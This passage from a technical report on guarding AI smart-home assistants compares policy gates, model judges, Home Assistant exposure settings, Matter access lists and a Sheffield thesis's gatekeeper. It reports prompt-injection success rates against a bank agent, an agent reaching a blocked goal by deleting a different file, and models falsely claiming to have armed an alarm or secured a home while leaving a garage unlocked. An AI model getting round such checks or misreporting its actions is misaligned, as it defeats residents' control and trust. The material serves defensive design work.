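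NOMOS also compares its gate with defences that work through the prompt. In a simulated bank, attackers hid instructions in files and messages that the agent read. They succeeded in 46.5% of runs without a defence. Marking the outside text as untrusted reduced this to 36.5%, and repeating the user's request in the prompt reduced it to 31.9%. The gate reduced it to zero because it refused payments to anyone the user had not named or paid before. However, in 8 of 288 runs the agent sent the payment to somebody already in the account's history, which the rules allowed.

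The gate also reduced the share of tasks completed when no attack was under way, from 79.2% to 70.8% for the bank agent and from 90.5% to 14.3% in a workplace chat system. Ordinary work in the chat system meant acting on names and links found in messages, and the gate couldn't distinguish those from an attacker's. Residents usually name the device they want, so a similar rule would probably reduce task completion much less in a home.

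### The gate against a second model

A household could instead ask a second model to judge every call. Yu and colleagues tested this on the airline tasks with a judge that read the whole conversation before each change:

| | Gate | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls for checking, in 250 simulations | 0 | 347 |
| Time for one check | about 3 microseconds | one model call |
| Average length of a simulation | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |
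| Tasks completed | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Tasks completed in all five attempts | 32.0% | 38.0% |

Neither difference in tasks completed is statistically significant. With only 50 tasks, a moderate advantage for either side could have gone undetected, so the study doesn't prove that the two are equally good. The speed difference is clear. When the researchers replaced the judge with a model running on local hardware, its score for completing a task in all five attempts fell to 16.0%, half the gate's score. This figure is more relevant to a home hub, which would have to run its judge locally or send the family's conversations to a company.

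The gate needs a model only when someone changes the policy. The researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model on their own hardware, so the policy never left the premises. The resulting airline rules did about as well as those from a commercial model and slightly better than 16 rules written by hand. A household could compile its rules overnight on a slow machine, since nobody is waiting for an answer.

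However, the local model produced candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the shop policy. Two omitted clauses, about where refunds may go and about exchanging an item for itself, account for 21 of the 40 violations that remained in the shop. Some compiled rules were also too strict. One, based on "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", blocked cabin upgrades that the policy allows.

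If a rule is missing, the gate has nothing to check and gives no sign of the problem, whereas a false block annoys someone, who then complains. A household with four rules should therefore read the compiled list and make sure all four are there. The same precaution applies to LACE, a system made for homes, because it also turns residents' own sentences into rules.

### From customer service to the home

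These tests of gates involved airlines, shops and banks, so none of the percentages predicts how often a home assistant would break a rule. The benchmark tasks often tempt the agent to break the policy, whereas most household requests break no rule. A household also shouldn't expect a gate to make its assistant succeed more often. If the gate blocks a resident's request to open the door at 23:00, no permitted plan would achieve the same result.

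The way the failures arise does carry over to a home. A smart lock resembles the airline's cancellation tool because it carries out a valid command without checking it against the household's rules. The agents' most common violation in both the airline and the shop was acting without the required confirmation, which Rule C forbids.

A gate adds little when the device already enforces the limit. Reddy and colleagues found no benefit from gates in a shop whose tools already rejected forbidden orders, and a bug in one gate made results slightly worse. If the thermostat refuses anything above 23 °C, a second check of that limit mainly adds maintenance work.

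### Rule A as code

Rule A forbids the assistant to unlock the front door between 22:00 and 06:00. Suppose that the lock accepts "lock", "unlock" and "toggle", which reverses its present state. The gate works out which devices a call would affect and runs this check for each one:

```
def rule_a(command, device, lock_state, clock):
    if device != "lock.front_door":
        return "pass"

    safe = (command in ("lock", "read_state")
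            or (command == "toggle" and lock_state == "unlocked"))
    if safe:
        return "pass"

    if clock is None or not clock.recently_synced:
        return "deny"
    if time(6, 0) <= clock.local_time < time(22, 0):
        return "pass"
    return "deny"
```

"Pass" means only that Rule A does not block the command. Rules C and D still apply. The check lists the safe commands and treats every other command as a possible unlock, so it also covers "turn off", which can unlock a door in Home Assistant.

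| Real time | Hub's clock | Command | Known lock state | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:59 | 21:59 | unlock | locked | pass, then Rule C asks an adult |
| 23:00 | 23:00 | unlock | locked | deny |
| 23:00 | 21:00, marked as synced | unlock | locked | pass, wrongly |
| 23:00 | not set | unlock | locked | deny |
| 21:59 | 21:59 | toggle | missing | pass, then Rule C asks an adult |
| 23:00 | 23:00 | toggle | missing | deny |

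The request at 21:59 passes Rule A, the gate prompts an adult to confirm it, and the adult taps "confirm" at 22:01. If the gate then unlocks the door without checking the time again, it breaks Rule A. The gate therefore has to recheck every rule immediately before it sends the command to the lock.

If the hub's clock is wrong, the code can work as written and still unlock the door at 23:00, when the rule forbids it. A wrong time zone could cause this even on a hub that synchronises its clock every hour. The check therefore guarantees the rule only if the information it receives is correct. Comparing the hub's clock with the time on an adult's phone would catch most such errors, and the check could deny the unlock whenever the two disagree.

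Missing information is easier to handle because the gate can detect it, but the result depends on how the rule is written. A simpler version of Rule A might say "deny if the time is between 22:00 and 06:00, otherwise pass". Without a clock, the program can't establish that it is night, so the door opens. Yu and colleagues describe the same problem in NOMOS. When a fact is missing, a prohibition that depends on it lets the call through, while a requirement blocks the call. The check above therefore requires proof that it is daytime.

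The same reasoning applies if the gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call go ahead then, to avoid new false blocks. This is reasonable in an experiment but wrong for a front door, because a power cut or a jammed sensor would disable the rule. Refusing the call is tolerable as long as residents can still use a key and open the door from the inside.

Asking is better when a resident can supply the missing fact. If someone wants the heating two degrees higher and the thermostat doesn't report its current target, the assistant can ask what temperature they want and check the answer against Rule B. It shouldn't ask an adult to approve an unlock when the time is unknown, because Rule A has no exception for adults and approval by phone would create one.

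### What should happen after a denial

The gate should tell the model why it refused. Otherwise the model may treat the refusal as a fault and try again. A suitable reason would be:

```
DENIED by Rule A: the front door stays locked from 22:00 to 06:00.
The door was not unlocked. Do not try another way.
```

In NOMOS, the agent receives the name of the rule and the sentence it is based on. Revealing the rule does little to help an attacker, because the gate doesn't accept claims as facts. When Yu and colleagues attacked it by asserting whatever the bank's rules required, such as the account holder's approval, the gate still refused every payment to the attacker's account.

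Giving the agent a reason for a refusal doesn't guarantee that it will respond sensibly. In one airline task, the agent repeatedly ran into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Repeated unlock requests would do no harm at the lock, but they would keep the resident waiting, so the gate should end the attempt after one or two refusals.

A rule checked in code should keep blocking a forbidden call, however many times the model proposes it. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a checker that returns a doubtful call to the agent with feedback. To avoid holding up the agent forever, it allows two revisions and then runs the next proposal without another check. That may suit a system meant to improve task success, but on a front door, a model that kept proposing a forbidden unlock would eventually get it through.

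The resident should hear a plain message, such as "The front door stays locked until six. Please use your key." Ordinary code should produce it, because a model could output "The door is open" when it isn't. One NOMOS agent sent a customer a message that its "automated policy gate" had blocked a booking. The message was accurate but didn't include what the customer could do next.

The model must also not reach the same goal by another route. In one of the NOMOS tests, the gate blocked the agent from deleting file 11, which the user had named, and the agent deleted file 1 instead. The gate allowed this because the number 1 appeared in the request as part of a numbered list. In the example household, a model that can't unlock the front door might open the garage, which no rule covers.

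To prevent this, the gate could keep a list of every tool that opens a way into the house. After refusing one, it would refuse the others until the resident makes a new request. The heating would remain available, so "make it warmer and let Sam in" at 23:15 would still warm the house. This rule depends on earlier events, and a system called Agent-C handles such rules more generally.

### Rules too vague for code

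Some rules, such as "don't disturb the baby", can't be written entirely as times and numbers. Code can keep the nursery lights off from 19:00 to 07:00. But whether the robot vacuum may run in the hallway at 14:00 depends on whether the baby is asleep, which the assistant may know only because a parent said "she's finally gone down".

A model can use that remark, and this is the best argument for a model as judge. In JevAct, code checks whatever the records can settle, and a separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. It gives a probability for each answer without writing any text, which makes it cheaper to run than a judge that explains itself. In a single round of 50 airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the results were:

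| Check before each change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, without checking it | 50.0% |
| Judge model only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and judge model | 72.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the rules checked in code. Adding the judge led to success on two more tasks out of 50, which could easily be luck. But airline policy consists largely of facts that code can check, so these tasks are a weak test for a rule like the one about the baby.

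Judges also make mistakes about simple facts. When Yu and colleagues asked a leading commercial model to review airline and shop calls, it ruled out some cabin changes because passengers might already have flown, even though every flight was in the future. So a judge should never decide whether it is after 22:00.

In the example household, the safest arrangement is to let the judge make decisions stricter but never looser. It could change "allow" to "ask" for the vacuum, but it could not overrule a denial under Rule A. A hidden instruction that misleads the judge might therefore let the vacuum run and wake the baby, but it could not open the door.

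The household also has to decide how sure the judge must be that a requirement isn't met before it objects. JevAct's judge objects only if it estimates at most a 5% chance that the requirement is met. If it estimated a 30% chance that vacuuming wouldn't wake the baby, the vacuum would start. Parents might prefer the assistant to ask them whenever the estimate is below 50%, even if that means more questions.

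## Home Assistant: limiting which devices the model can reach

Home Assistant mainly limits which devices and functions the model can name before it writes a call, whereas a gate checks the call afterward. How much the model can reach depends on whether the owner connects it through the platform's own voice assistant, through a server for outside AI apps, or with an access token for the full programming interface.

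### Assist, intents and the exposure list

Assist is Home Assistant's built-in voice assistant. It works through intents, which are named requests such as "turn on" with blanks for a device or area. When an owner connects a language model to Assist, the model receives these intents as tools. According to Home Assistant's developer documentation, the model has the same capabilities as the built-in assistant and can reach the same devices, and it can't perform administrative tasks.

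The owner decides which devices the model can reach by editing the exposure list. Each entry is an entity, meaning one reading or function of a device, so the household could expose a sensor that reports whether the front door is shut and still hide the bolt. According to Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist*, the list is meant to prevent voice commands from inadvertently controlling sensitive devices such as locks and garage doors. The guide doesn't list the device types that a new installation exposes by default, so the household should check in the Expose tab that the lock is off the list. Exposing the lock by mistake has also become easier, because the November 2026 version lets owners select many entities in a table and expose them together (Releasebot, *Home Assistant Release Notes*, 2026).

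The list of exposed entities applies to both hosted models and models in the home. Home Assistant's *Ollama* covers models that the Ollama program runs on the household's own computer. The list takes up part of a model's limited input, so keeping it short helps accuracy as well as security. Home Assistant recommends exposing fewer than 25 entities to a local model.

The exposure list also limits the commands that Assist's sentence matcher handles. By default, commands go to the matcher before the model, according to Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025).

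The exposure list doesn't limit sentence triggers, which are automations that the owner has tied to a spoken phrase. Home Assistant checks for these before it passes a sentence to the model. If an adult has set "open sesame" to unlock the front door, the phrase will still work after someone removes the lock from the exposure list, and dialogue from a film could trigger it.

### Rules A to D with exposure alone

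Suppose the household relies on the exposure list and has no gate. For each rule, it can either hide the device or expose it:

| Rule | Device hidden | Device exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A: no unlocking from 22:00 to 06:00 | kept, but the assistant can't unlock during the other 16 hours either | the model can unlock at night |
| B: heating from 16 to 23 °C | kept, but nobody can change the heating through the assistant | only the thermostat's own limits apply |
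| C: unlocking needs an adult's confirmation | kept, but confirming achieves nothing | the model can unlock without asking |
| D: guests control only lights | kept, but residents lose the lock and heating too | guests can operate both |

Each entry in the list either exposes or hides one entity, and can't specify a time, a temperature or a speaker. It also can't allow one command and block another. An adult in bed at 23:00 might want the assistant to lock the front door, which Rule A allows, but exposing the bolt for locking also exposes it for unlocking. Owners can set different entries for Assist, Google Assistant and Alexa, but not for different people.

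Hiding works best for devices nobody needs to control by voice. For example, removing the windows from the list would make up for the missing window rule without any code.

A programmer can set somewhat finer limits. Home Assistant assembles the model's tools for each request, and an integration (a component that connects a product or service) can offer different tools depending on which device the request came from. A custom heating tool could be available from the hallway hub but not from a speaker in the guest room. The limit applies to the room rather than the person, so a guest can still control the heating from the hallway. The data sent with a request has no field for a recognised voice.

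### Scripts as tools

A script in Home Assistant is a stored sequence of actions. According to Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents*, an exposed script becomes a tool that the model can call directly. The model learns what the script does from the owner's descriptions of it and its input fields. The household can therefore hide the lock and still let Sam in at noon, by exposing a script like this one:

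```
let_visitor_in:
  description: Unlocks the front door for a visitor, 06:00 to 22:00 only.
  sequence:
    - if:
        - condition: time
          after: "06:00:00"
          before: "22:00:00"
      then:
        - action: lock.unlock
          target:
            entity_id: lock.front_door
        - stop: "Unlock command sent to the front door."
      else:
        - stop: "Refused. The door stays locked from 22:00 to 06:00."
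```

The model can call this script at any hour, but the unlock command runs only in the daytime. The script has no input fields, so the model can't choose another door. The "stop" lines give the model a result to report. Without one, the model may make up a reply or treat the missing result as a failure.

The same script can enforce Rule C. Before the time check, the script would send a request to an adult's phone and wait for a tap. By default, a waiting step in a Home Assistant script continues when it times out, so the owner has to change that setting. Otherwise, ignoring the request would have the same effect as approving it.

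All of this fails if the owner exposes the lock as well, because the model can then unlock it without using the script.

Scripts can also do more than their names suggest. A "welcome home" script might turn on the hall lights and unlock the front door. If the household exposed it to the model, a guest could unlock the door at midnight with a harmless-sounding request, against Rules A, C and D. A "good night" script that lowers the heating to 14 °C would break Rule B every evening. The model receives only a script's description, so if an adult later adds an unlock command without updating the description, the model can't detect the change.

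Input fields cause a similar problem. If the script above took the name of a door as an input and passed it to the unlock command, the model could open any lock in the house. The household should specify the device inside the script and read every step before exposing the script to the model, and again after each edit. Scripts don't appear among the exposed devices in Assist's debugging view, so the owner has to check that one works by making a test request and looking at the resulting tool calls.

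### The Model Context Protocol server

AI apps such as Claude and ChatGPT can connect to Home Assistant through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for offering tools to AI programs. Home Assistant acts as the server, the side that offers the tools. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes two built-in sets:

| | "Device control" set | "Home Assistant" set |
|---|---|---|
| Can read | exposed entities | all entities, logs and history |
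| Can change | exposed entities | anything that a Home Assistant action can change |
| Administrators only? | no, if the app uses the set's own address | yes |

An action is anything Home Assistant can do, and Home Assistant's *List of available actions* gives examples from turning on a light to restarting the system. Unlocking a door is also an action, so an app with the second set can unlock the front door even if the lock isn't on the exposure list.

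By default, the server's main address offers every set, including any that integrations add later. It requires an administrator account, and its read-only option is off. Owners who installed the server before these options existed keep their earlier selection.

The administrator requirement keeps guests out, but it does little against prompt injection because the adult who connects the app is usually the administrator. An attack like the calendar one could then make the model act with that adult's full permissions.

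The household can avoid this by turning off the option that exposes all tools and selecting only "Device control". It could also give the app an ordinary account and the separate address for that set of tools. The read-only option is less dependable because it applies only to the main address, so an app with an administrator's login can still change things through each set's separate address. It also relies on labels that programmers attach to their tools. The filter safely treats an unlabelled tool as one that changes things, but it would let through a tool wrongly labelled as read-only.

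Claude asks the user before it uses a tool, unless the user has chosen to always allow that tool. This extra check is useful, but it happens in the AI app, so Home Assistant can't detect whether anyone confirmed or which adult did. The household therefore can't rely on this check for Rule C.

A model that runs at home can use the same two sets. According to Releasebot, an administrator must attach each set to the model first. The administrator set doesn't work from voice satellites, the small speakers with microphones placed around the house, so the same local model can do more when an adult types to it in the Home Assistant app than when anyone speaks to it through a satellite. Since November, only the user who started an AI conversation can continue it, so a guest with a separate account can't take over an administrator's session.

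The administrator tools are growing quickly. The November version let AI assistants search for actions and call them, and its release notes advised owners to give an assistant only as much access as they were comfortable with. A month later, *2026.12* (Nijhof, 2026) announced an AI assistant that helps people set up their homes and, according to Releasebot, can add integrations and reorganise devices and rooms. An update can therefore extend what a connected model may do without anyone changing a setting, so the household should review its choice of tools after each update.

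### An access token instead of Assist

Some developers bypass Assist. In October 2026, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez described an agent at Oregon State University in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*. It used Home Assistant's REST API, the web interface through which other programs manage devices, integrations and automations. They rejected Assist because they wanted the agent to have more autonomy, and Assist was limited to intents and exposed entities and excluded all administrative tasks.

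The agent used a temporary access token, a secret string that Home Assistant accepts in place of a login. The token was meant to simulate a privileged user's access, and an authorised person could revoke it at any time. The researchers wrote each of the agent's tools themselves and left out the functions that control the operating system and network. They connected both simulated and real devices, such as a smart light, but no critical ones.

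When the researchers asked for information from the parts they had left out, the agent couldn't get it, even though it tried the tools it did have. In a home, a model that can't unlock the front door might likewise try the garage.

The argument for the extra authority is that Assist can't repair a broken smart home. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested six models on 25 problems such as failed automations and cloud outages, using the F1 score, which penalizes both missing and unnecessary commands. The best combination of model and method averaged 48.6%, with a margin of about 10 points. On requests involving several devices, which need no administrative rights, the best score was 89.9%. The two tests also differ in other ways, but given these results, it would be safer for an agent to suggest repairs and an adult to carry them out.

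A token has no exposure list and carries the authority of the account that created it, so in the Oregon State study the handwritten tools set the limits. If an agent can also read files or run commands on the computer where the token is stored, it could bypass those tools by using the token directly. The Hermes agent from Nous Research also uses a single long-lived token, and entering it switches on all the tools for controlling devices. The household should create such a token from an account with as few rights as possible and revoke it when nobody needs it. The December version of Home Assistant helps by showing when each long-lived token was last used.

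### Actions that happen later

The Oregon State agent could also write working automations, stored instructions that Home Assistant runs at a set time or when a certain event occurs. SmartHomeScene's *Home Assistant MCP Server Complete Guide* lists writing automations among the things an AI assistant can do over the protocol. This is a problem for any check on the model's own calls.

Suppose an adult says at 15:00, "Sam's coming late, make sure the door's open tonight." The model saves this automation:

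```
triggers:
  - trigger: time
    at: "23:00:00"
actions:
  - action: lock.unlock
    target:
      entity_id: lock.front_door
```

A check could sit at either of two points, between the model and its tools or between Home Assistant and the lock:

| Time | Event | What a check on tool calls receives | What a check on lock commands receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | the model saves the automation | a request to create an automation | nothing |
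| 23:00 | Home Assistant runs it | nothing | an unlock command at 23:00, which Rule A forbids |

The first check could read the automation before saving it, and in this case it would find the unlock command. But an automation can also start when a sensor changes, at an hour nobody can predict, or run a script that contains the unlock command, which someone might add weeks after the check. Withholding every tool that creates or edits automations and scripts is more reliable, as is saving the model's automations as drafts that an adult has to switch on.

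The second check catches the unlock whatever caused it, but has less information about where the command came from. Rule A restricts the assistant, not the residents, so an adult may still unlock the door from a phone at 23:00. A check that receives only the command and the time would block the adult too. Home Assistant records the user and the cause of each action, which would help, but here it would record the automation as the cause, not the model that wrote it. The system would have to mark the automation as the assistant's work at 15:00 and keep that mark until 23:00.

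The example household could apply Rules C and D in a check on tool calls, where the speaker and the conversation are still known. If the adults accept that they will need a key after 22:00, a check next to the lock could apply Rule A to every command from software. The household would still need to withhold the tools for creating automations, because an automation could otherwise unlock the door at 18:00 without the confirmation that Rule C requires.

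Neither check would detect the model disabling a safeguard. Suppose an automation locks the front door every night at 22:00. A model that can call any action can switch that automation off, and the door then stays unlocked all night even though the model never sent an unlock command. None of the four rules forbids this, so the household would need another rule that protects its automations from the assistant.

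### Access control lists in Matter

The lock itself can run the check, instead of the hub. Matter, a standard that lets smart-home products from different makers work together, requires each device to keep an access control list. Each entry names one or more controllers (the hubs or apps that send commands) and sets their level of privilege. An entry can cover the whole device or only one of its functions. The device refuses any request that no entry allows.

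The main levels are view, operate, manage and administer. For the front door, the list might amount to this:

| Controller | Privilege | Result at the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Home Assistant hub | administer | can lock, unlock and edit this list |
| Display in the guest room | view | can show whether the door is locked, but can't unlock it |

The lock itself enforces these limits, so they hold even if the display malfunctions or an attacker takes it over. Home Assistant's exposure list can't provide this protection because it affects only requests that pass through Home Assistant.

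However, the entries don't specify times or people, so an entry that allows the hub to unlock the door at noon also allows it at midnight. The lock also identifies only the controller that sent a command. The hub sends the same command under its own identity whether an adult taps "unlock" in the Home Assistant app or the model requests an unlock, so the lock can't accept the adult's request and refuse the model's.

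The household could separate the two by giving the assistant its own controller, with operate privilege for the lights and view privilege for the lock. This controller would have to join the hub's Matter network as an ordinary member. If it set up a separate network with the lock, it would become an administrator there and could grant itself the right to unlock. The lock would then refuse every unlock command from the assistant's controller, but it would still accept one from an automation the model had placed on the main hub. As with the exposure list, Sam would also have to wait at noon for a resident to open the door.

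The arrangement suits Rule B better. Matter requires a higher privilege to change a thermostat's built-in temperature limits than to change its target. An adult could set the limits to 16 and 23 °C and give the assistant's controller only the operate privilege. The model could then adjust the heating within that range but not change the limits.

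## The Sheffield gatekeeper: checking each command from a local model

Home Assistant's exposure list limits which devices a model can reach, but not the values it can set. A gate between the model and the devices can check both. In *Speaking to the Edge*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, Hewitt (2026) built and tested such a gate as part of a voice assistant that runs entirely in the home.

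### The assistant and its test commands

A small box with a microphone and a screen listens for the wake word, then sends the recording to a computer in the same home. Whisper turns the speech into text. A language model receives the text along with a list of every device and its current settings, and returns proposed changes to the settings with a one-sentence explanation. Hewitt's gate, called the gatekeeper, checks each proposed setting and passes the acceptable ones to the devices. In the tests, LEDs and a small display stood in for real appliances.

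The computer's graphics card has 24 GB of memory, far more than most home hubs, so the results apply to a gaming PC, not a cheap speaker.

Hewitt assembled 440 spoken commands covering 39 kinds of request. Of these, 235 name a device, 155 name only a property, such as "make the glow 30 percent", and 50 describe a goal, such as saving energy. Only the first two groups, 390 commands in total, have correct answers that a program can check. The models received the commands in three simulated homes, with 6, 12 and 24 devices. The smallest home contains only lights, so the right response to most commands there is to do nothing.

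### What the models got wrong

Hewitt compared 14 models and variants using the same short prompt. The table shows how often six of them gave a fully correct answer, meaning the right device, property and value, or no action when nothing suitable existed:

| Model | Home with 6 lights | Home with 24 devices |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.0% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.5% | 79.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.0% | 79.7% |
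| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.2% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.5% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.1% | 72.8% |

Mistral did badly in the smallest home because it kept acting on commands that no device there could carry out. In the largest home, the better models made the opposite mistake. Qwen2.5 14B did nothing in 12.6% of cases where it should have acted, and chose a wrong value in 5.4%. It never invented a device, whereas the older WizardLM2 7B did so in 8.2% of cases. Models also invented attributes that a device didn't have. When asked to set a bedroom air purifier to 30, Qwen tried to set its humidity, which the purifier couldn't control.

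Much of the models' restraint came from one instruction in the prompt to return an empty answer if no device was relevant. When Hewitt removed it, Gemma's score in the home with 6 lights fell from 98.5% to 20.8%. Qwen's fell from 99.0% to 79.7%, but its score in the largest home rose from 77.7% to 83.6%. A longer prompt with explicit reasoning steps raised Qwen's score in the largest home to 84.4%. No prompt removed all the errors, so Hewitt added the gatekeeper.

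### How the gatekeeper checks a command

The gatekeeper reads a file that lists each device, its attributes and the values each attribute accepts. In Hewitt's example, the entries for the heating and the front door contain this information:

| Device | Attribute | Options or range | Current setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | power | on, off | on |
| Heating | temperature | 14 to 35 °C, in steps of 0.5 | 17 °C |
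| Front door lock | bolt | locked, unlocked | locked |

For each change that the model proposes, the gatekeeper checks:

1. whether the file contains the device
2. whether that device has the attribute
3. whether the value is one of the listed options, if the attribute has a list
4. whether the value is within the range and on a permitted step, if the attribute is numeric

Free text, such as the name of a song, passes without a check on its content.

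The gatekeeper checks each attribute separately, so it can let part of a command through. When someone asked for the air conditioning at 95, Qwen proposed switching it on and setting it to 95. The gatekeeper rejected the temperature, but "on" is a valid option, so the air conditioning could still start at its previous target. It would be safer to refuse every change to a device if any of them fails the check. A rejected heating target needn't block a change to the lights, because they are a separate device.

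This format can express Rule B but can't specify a time, a speaker or a confirmation. If the household deletes "unlocked" from the front door's options, the assistant can lock the door at 23:00 but never unlock it, a restriction the exposure list can't express. That satisfies Rule A but also prevents the assistant from unlocking the door in the daytime.

Hewitt suggests adding user permissions to the file and letting residents authorise sensitive actions from a smartwatch. The prototype already has a watch, but double-tapping it only wakes the assistant. A tap on an adult's watch could serve the purpose of Rule C, as long as the model can't produce the tap itself.

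### What it blocked and what it let through

For the full test, Hewitt played recordings of the 390 commands through a laptop 40 cm from the microphone. About three-quarters of the recordings had a television, music or other activity in the background. Qwen2.5 14B didn't fit into the graphics card's memory alongside Whisper, so Hewitt used a compressed version and compared it with the 7B model:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B, compressed |
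|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition accuracy | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| Model proposed a change | 73.6% | 80.5% |
| Correct before the gatekeeper | 72.1% | 78.5% |
| Gatekeeper blocked something | 7.7% | 9.2% |
| Correct after the gatekeeper | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| Average time from end of command to device update | 1.98 s | 2.71 s |

Hewitt sorted 35 of the larger model's blocked commands by cause. The causes were a value that wasn't among the listed options (16), an invented attribute (12), a number outside the range (5) and an invented device (2).

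The larger model triggered more blocks partly because it proposed more changes. The gatekeeper intervened in about 10.5% of the commands for which the smaller model proposed a change, and about 11.5% for the larger model. These rates are too close to show that either model needs the gatekeeper more.

With the larger model, about 70 of the 390 commands still ended with the wrong outcome, twice as many as the gatekeeper blocked. In some of these, the model probably made a wrong change that passed every check, and in others it did nothing. Hewitt doesn't count the two separately, so the thesis doesn't show how many harmful or unwanted changes got through.

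It also gives no rate of false blocks, and the scoring could hide some of them. Before the test, Hewitt passed the correct answers through the same gatekeeper. If the rules rejected a correct answer, "no change" became the expected outcome, and blocking the command counted as a success. This is reasonable for a request that would exceed a safety limit. But if the household's file wrongly omitted a permitted setting, each resulting false block would also count as correct. The scoring also makes the rise in accuracy between the two rows of the table an unreliable measure of the gatekeeper's benefit.

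The examples suggest that some blocks would annoy residents. When someone asked the assistant to lock a bay window, the model tried to set it to "locked", but the file allowed only "open" and "closed". The person probably wanted the window shut, but the gatekeeper blocked the command and the window stayed as it was. In an earlier test with a similar request, the model gave the right setting after Hewitt told it that the window could only be closed.

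Hewitt describes the added delay as minimal but didn't time the gatekeeper separately. The totals in the table include a fixed one-second wait to make sure the speaker has finished. Comparing a value with a list or range takes very little computation, so the gatekeeper probably accounts for almost none of the delay.

### Rule B with targets of 19, 90 and "warm"

Hewitt's own heating range runs from 14 to 35 °C, so a target of 26 °C would pass. To enforce Rule B, the household narrows the range to 16–23 °C. It also has to decide whether the gate should refuse a value outside the range or trim it to the nearest limit, which Hewitt suggests as a possible improvement:

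| Target from the model | Check | If the gate refuses | If the gate trims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | within the range | set to 19 °C | set to 19 °C |
| 90 | above 23 | target unchanged | set to 23 °C |
| "warm" | not a number | target unchanged | no nearest limit, so target unchanged |

Trimming a request to the 23 °C limit works well when the request is only slightly too high. A resident who asks for 24 °C would probably accept 23 °C. But a target of 90 is more likely a mistake. "Nineteen" and "ninety" sound alike, so the resident may have wanted 19 °C but would get 23 °C. A guest who thinks in Fahrenheit might ask for 68, meaning 20 °C, and would also get 23 °C.

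Trimming can even move the heating in the wrong direction. In one of Hewitt's tests, someone asked the assistant to move the television back two channels, and the model returned channel −2 instead of working out the new number. Suppose it made a similar mistake with "two degrees warmer" and returned a target of 2 °C. Trimming would raise this to the 16 °C minimum, so if the heating had been set to 19 °C, the resident's request for more heat would lower the target by three degrees.

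All these outcomes comply with Rule B, but the choice between refusing and trimming affects whether the resident gets what they asked for. A sensible compromise would be to trim values up to one degree outside a limit and tell the resident, and to refuse anything further out. The assistant could then ask, "Did you mean 19?"

The household could define "warm" in code as a number, such as 21 °C. Or the gate could send the error back to the model and check its next answer the same way. Hewitt warns that this could cause loops and extra delay, so one retry is probably enough.

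Rule B's number check catches targets below 16 °C, but "off" is also a valid option for the heating, so the model can still switch it off in January. If the rule is meant to prevent a cold house, the household should remove "off" from the options.

Hewitt also suggests correcting device names that are almost right. The thesis gives the example of a model writing "living_room_lamp" instead of "living_room_light", but its largest test home contains both. The risk is greater with locks, because a program that looks for similar names might change "back_door_lock" to "front_door_lock", so the gate should require an exact name for any lock.

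### Limits inside the thermostat

A thermostat can enforce a range too. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Application Cluster Specification* (2023) sets out common interfaces for Matter devices, including thermostats. A Matter thermostat can have two pairs of heating limits, one set by the manufacturer and one set by the user.

BoxMatrix's *thermostat server*, a copy of Matter's reference code, has a function that adjusts a requested heating target to fit within the thermostat's limits instead of refusing it. If the user hasn't set any limits, the code in Pigweed's *Thermostat deadband handling* uses the manufacturer's. The example device in BoxMatrix's *thermostat manager* has manufacturer limits of 500 and 3000, which mean 5 °C and 30 °C because Matter measures temperature in hundredths of a degree. A thermostat with those limits would therefore accept 26 °C until an adult set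 the user limits to 1600 and 2300 (16 °C and 23 °C).

The gate's own check is still useful when a thermostat trims out-of-range settings to its own limit. Without the check, a misheard 90 would reach the thermostat and be reduced to 23 °C without the resident being asked about it.

A call can also pass the gate and fail at the thermostat for reasons unrelated to the range. Google's *ThermostatTemperatureSetpoint Schema*, which documents the interface to Nest thermostats, lists one error for commands sent while the thermostat is in manual eco mode and another for a cooling target that isn't higher than the heating target. The assistant should therefore read the target back from the thermostat and report that number, instead of assuming the change took effect.

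### The garage that stayed unlocked

The three models that Hewitt tested on openly dangerous commands all refused to flood the house or set it on fire. An ordinary request to guard the home caused more trouble. Qwen responded with these settings:

```
{"security_cam":     {"state": "on"},
 "front_door_lock":  {"state": "locked"},
 "garage_door_lock": {"state": "unlocked"}}
```

The model then generated the explanation that it had "enabled security measures to guard the home". The gatekeeper's file contains all three devices, and "unlocked" is one of the garage lock's two options, so every check passes. The gatekeeper compares the command with what the devices can do, and receives no statement of what the resident wanted.

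The garage was already unlocked in the home description that Hewitt gave the model. Qwen may have copied that setting into its answer, which left the lock unchanged. Extending Rule C to the garage would require an adult's confirmation before the assistant unlocked it, but a gate that ignored unchanged settings would still have let this answer through.

Two other rules could catch the problem:

- The gate asks a resident whenever one command locks one door and sets another to unlocked. It can do this without interpreting the request, although it would also question someone who really wanted the front door locked and the garage open.
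- The household creates a fixed "secure the home" action that locks every door. The model only chooses the action, and ordinary code sets the locks and checks that each one has actually locked.

The second rule is stronger because a gate that can only block commands can't supply a missing one. The rule still depends on the model interpreting "guard the home" as a request for that action. In another test, someone asked the assistant to "enable arming in the flat", and Qwen set an alarm clock for 9:00 on Saturday but reported that it had armed the security system. The alarm clock, the time and the day were all valid, so the gatekeeper did not block the command.

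A vague request can produce many unwanted changes. When asked to simulate a library on the moon, Qwen returned settings for all 24 devices in the home, including turning off the washing machine and the heating. Under the rules in Hewitt's file, the gatekeeper would have stopped only one of these, a brightness level for a hallway light that could only turn on and off. Requiring confirmation for any command that changes more than a set number of devices would catch this, though the household would need an exception for "turn everything off".

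### Accuracy on larger benchmarks

Other tests suggest that small models are still unreliable, including in ways that the gatekeeper can't catch. In HomeBench, Li and colleagues tested models in 100 simulated homes with at least 47 devices each. Some requests were impossible because the device or function didn't exist, and the correct response was to report an error. The table shows success on requests involving one device, with and without four worked examples in the prompt:

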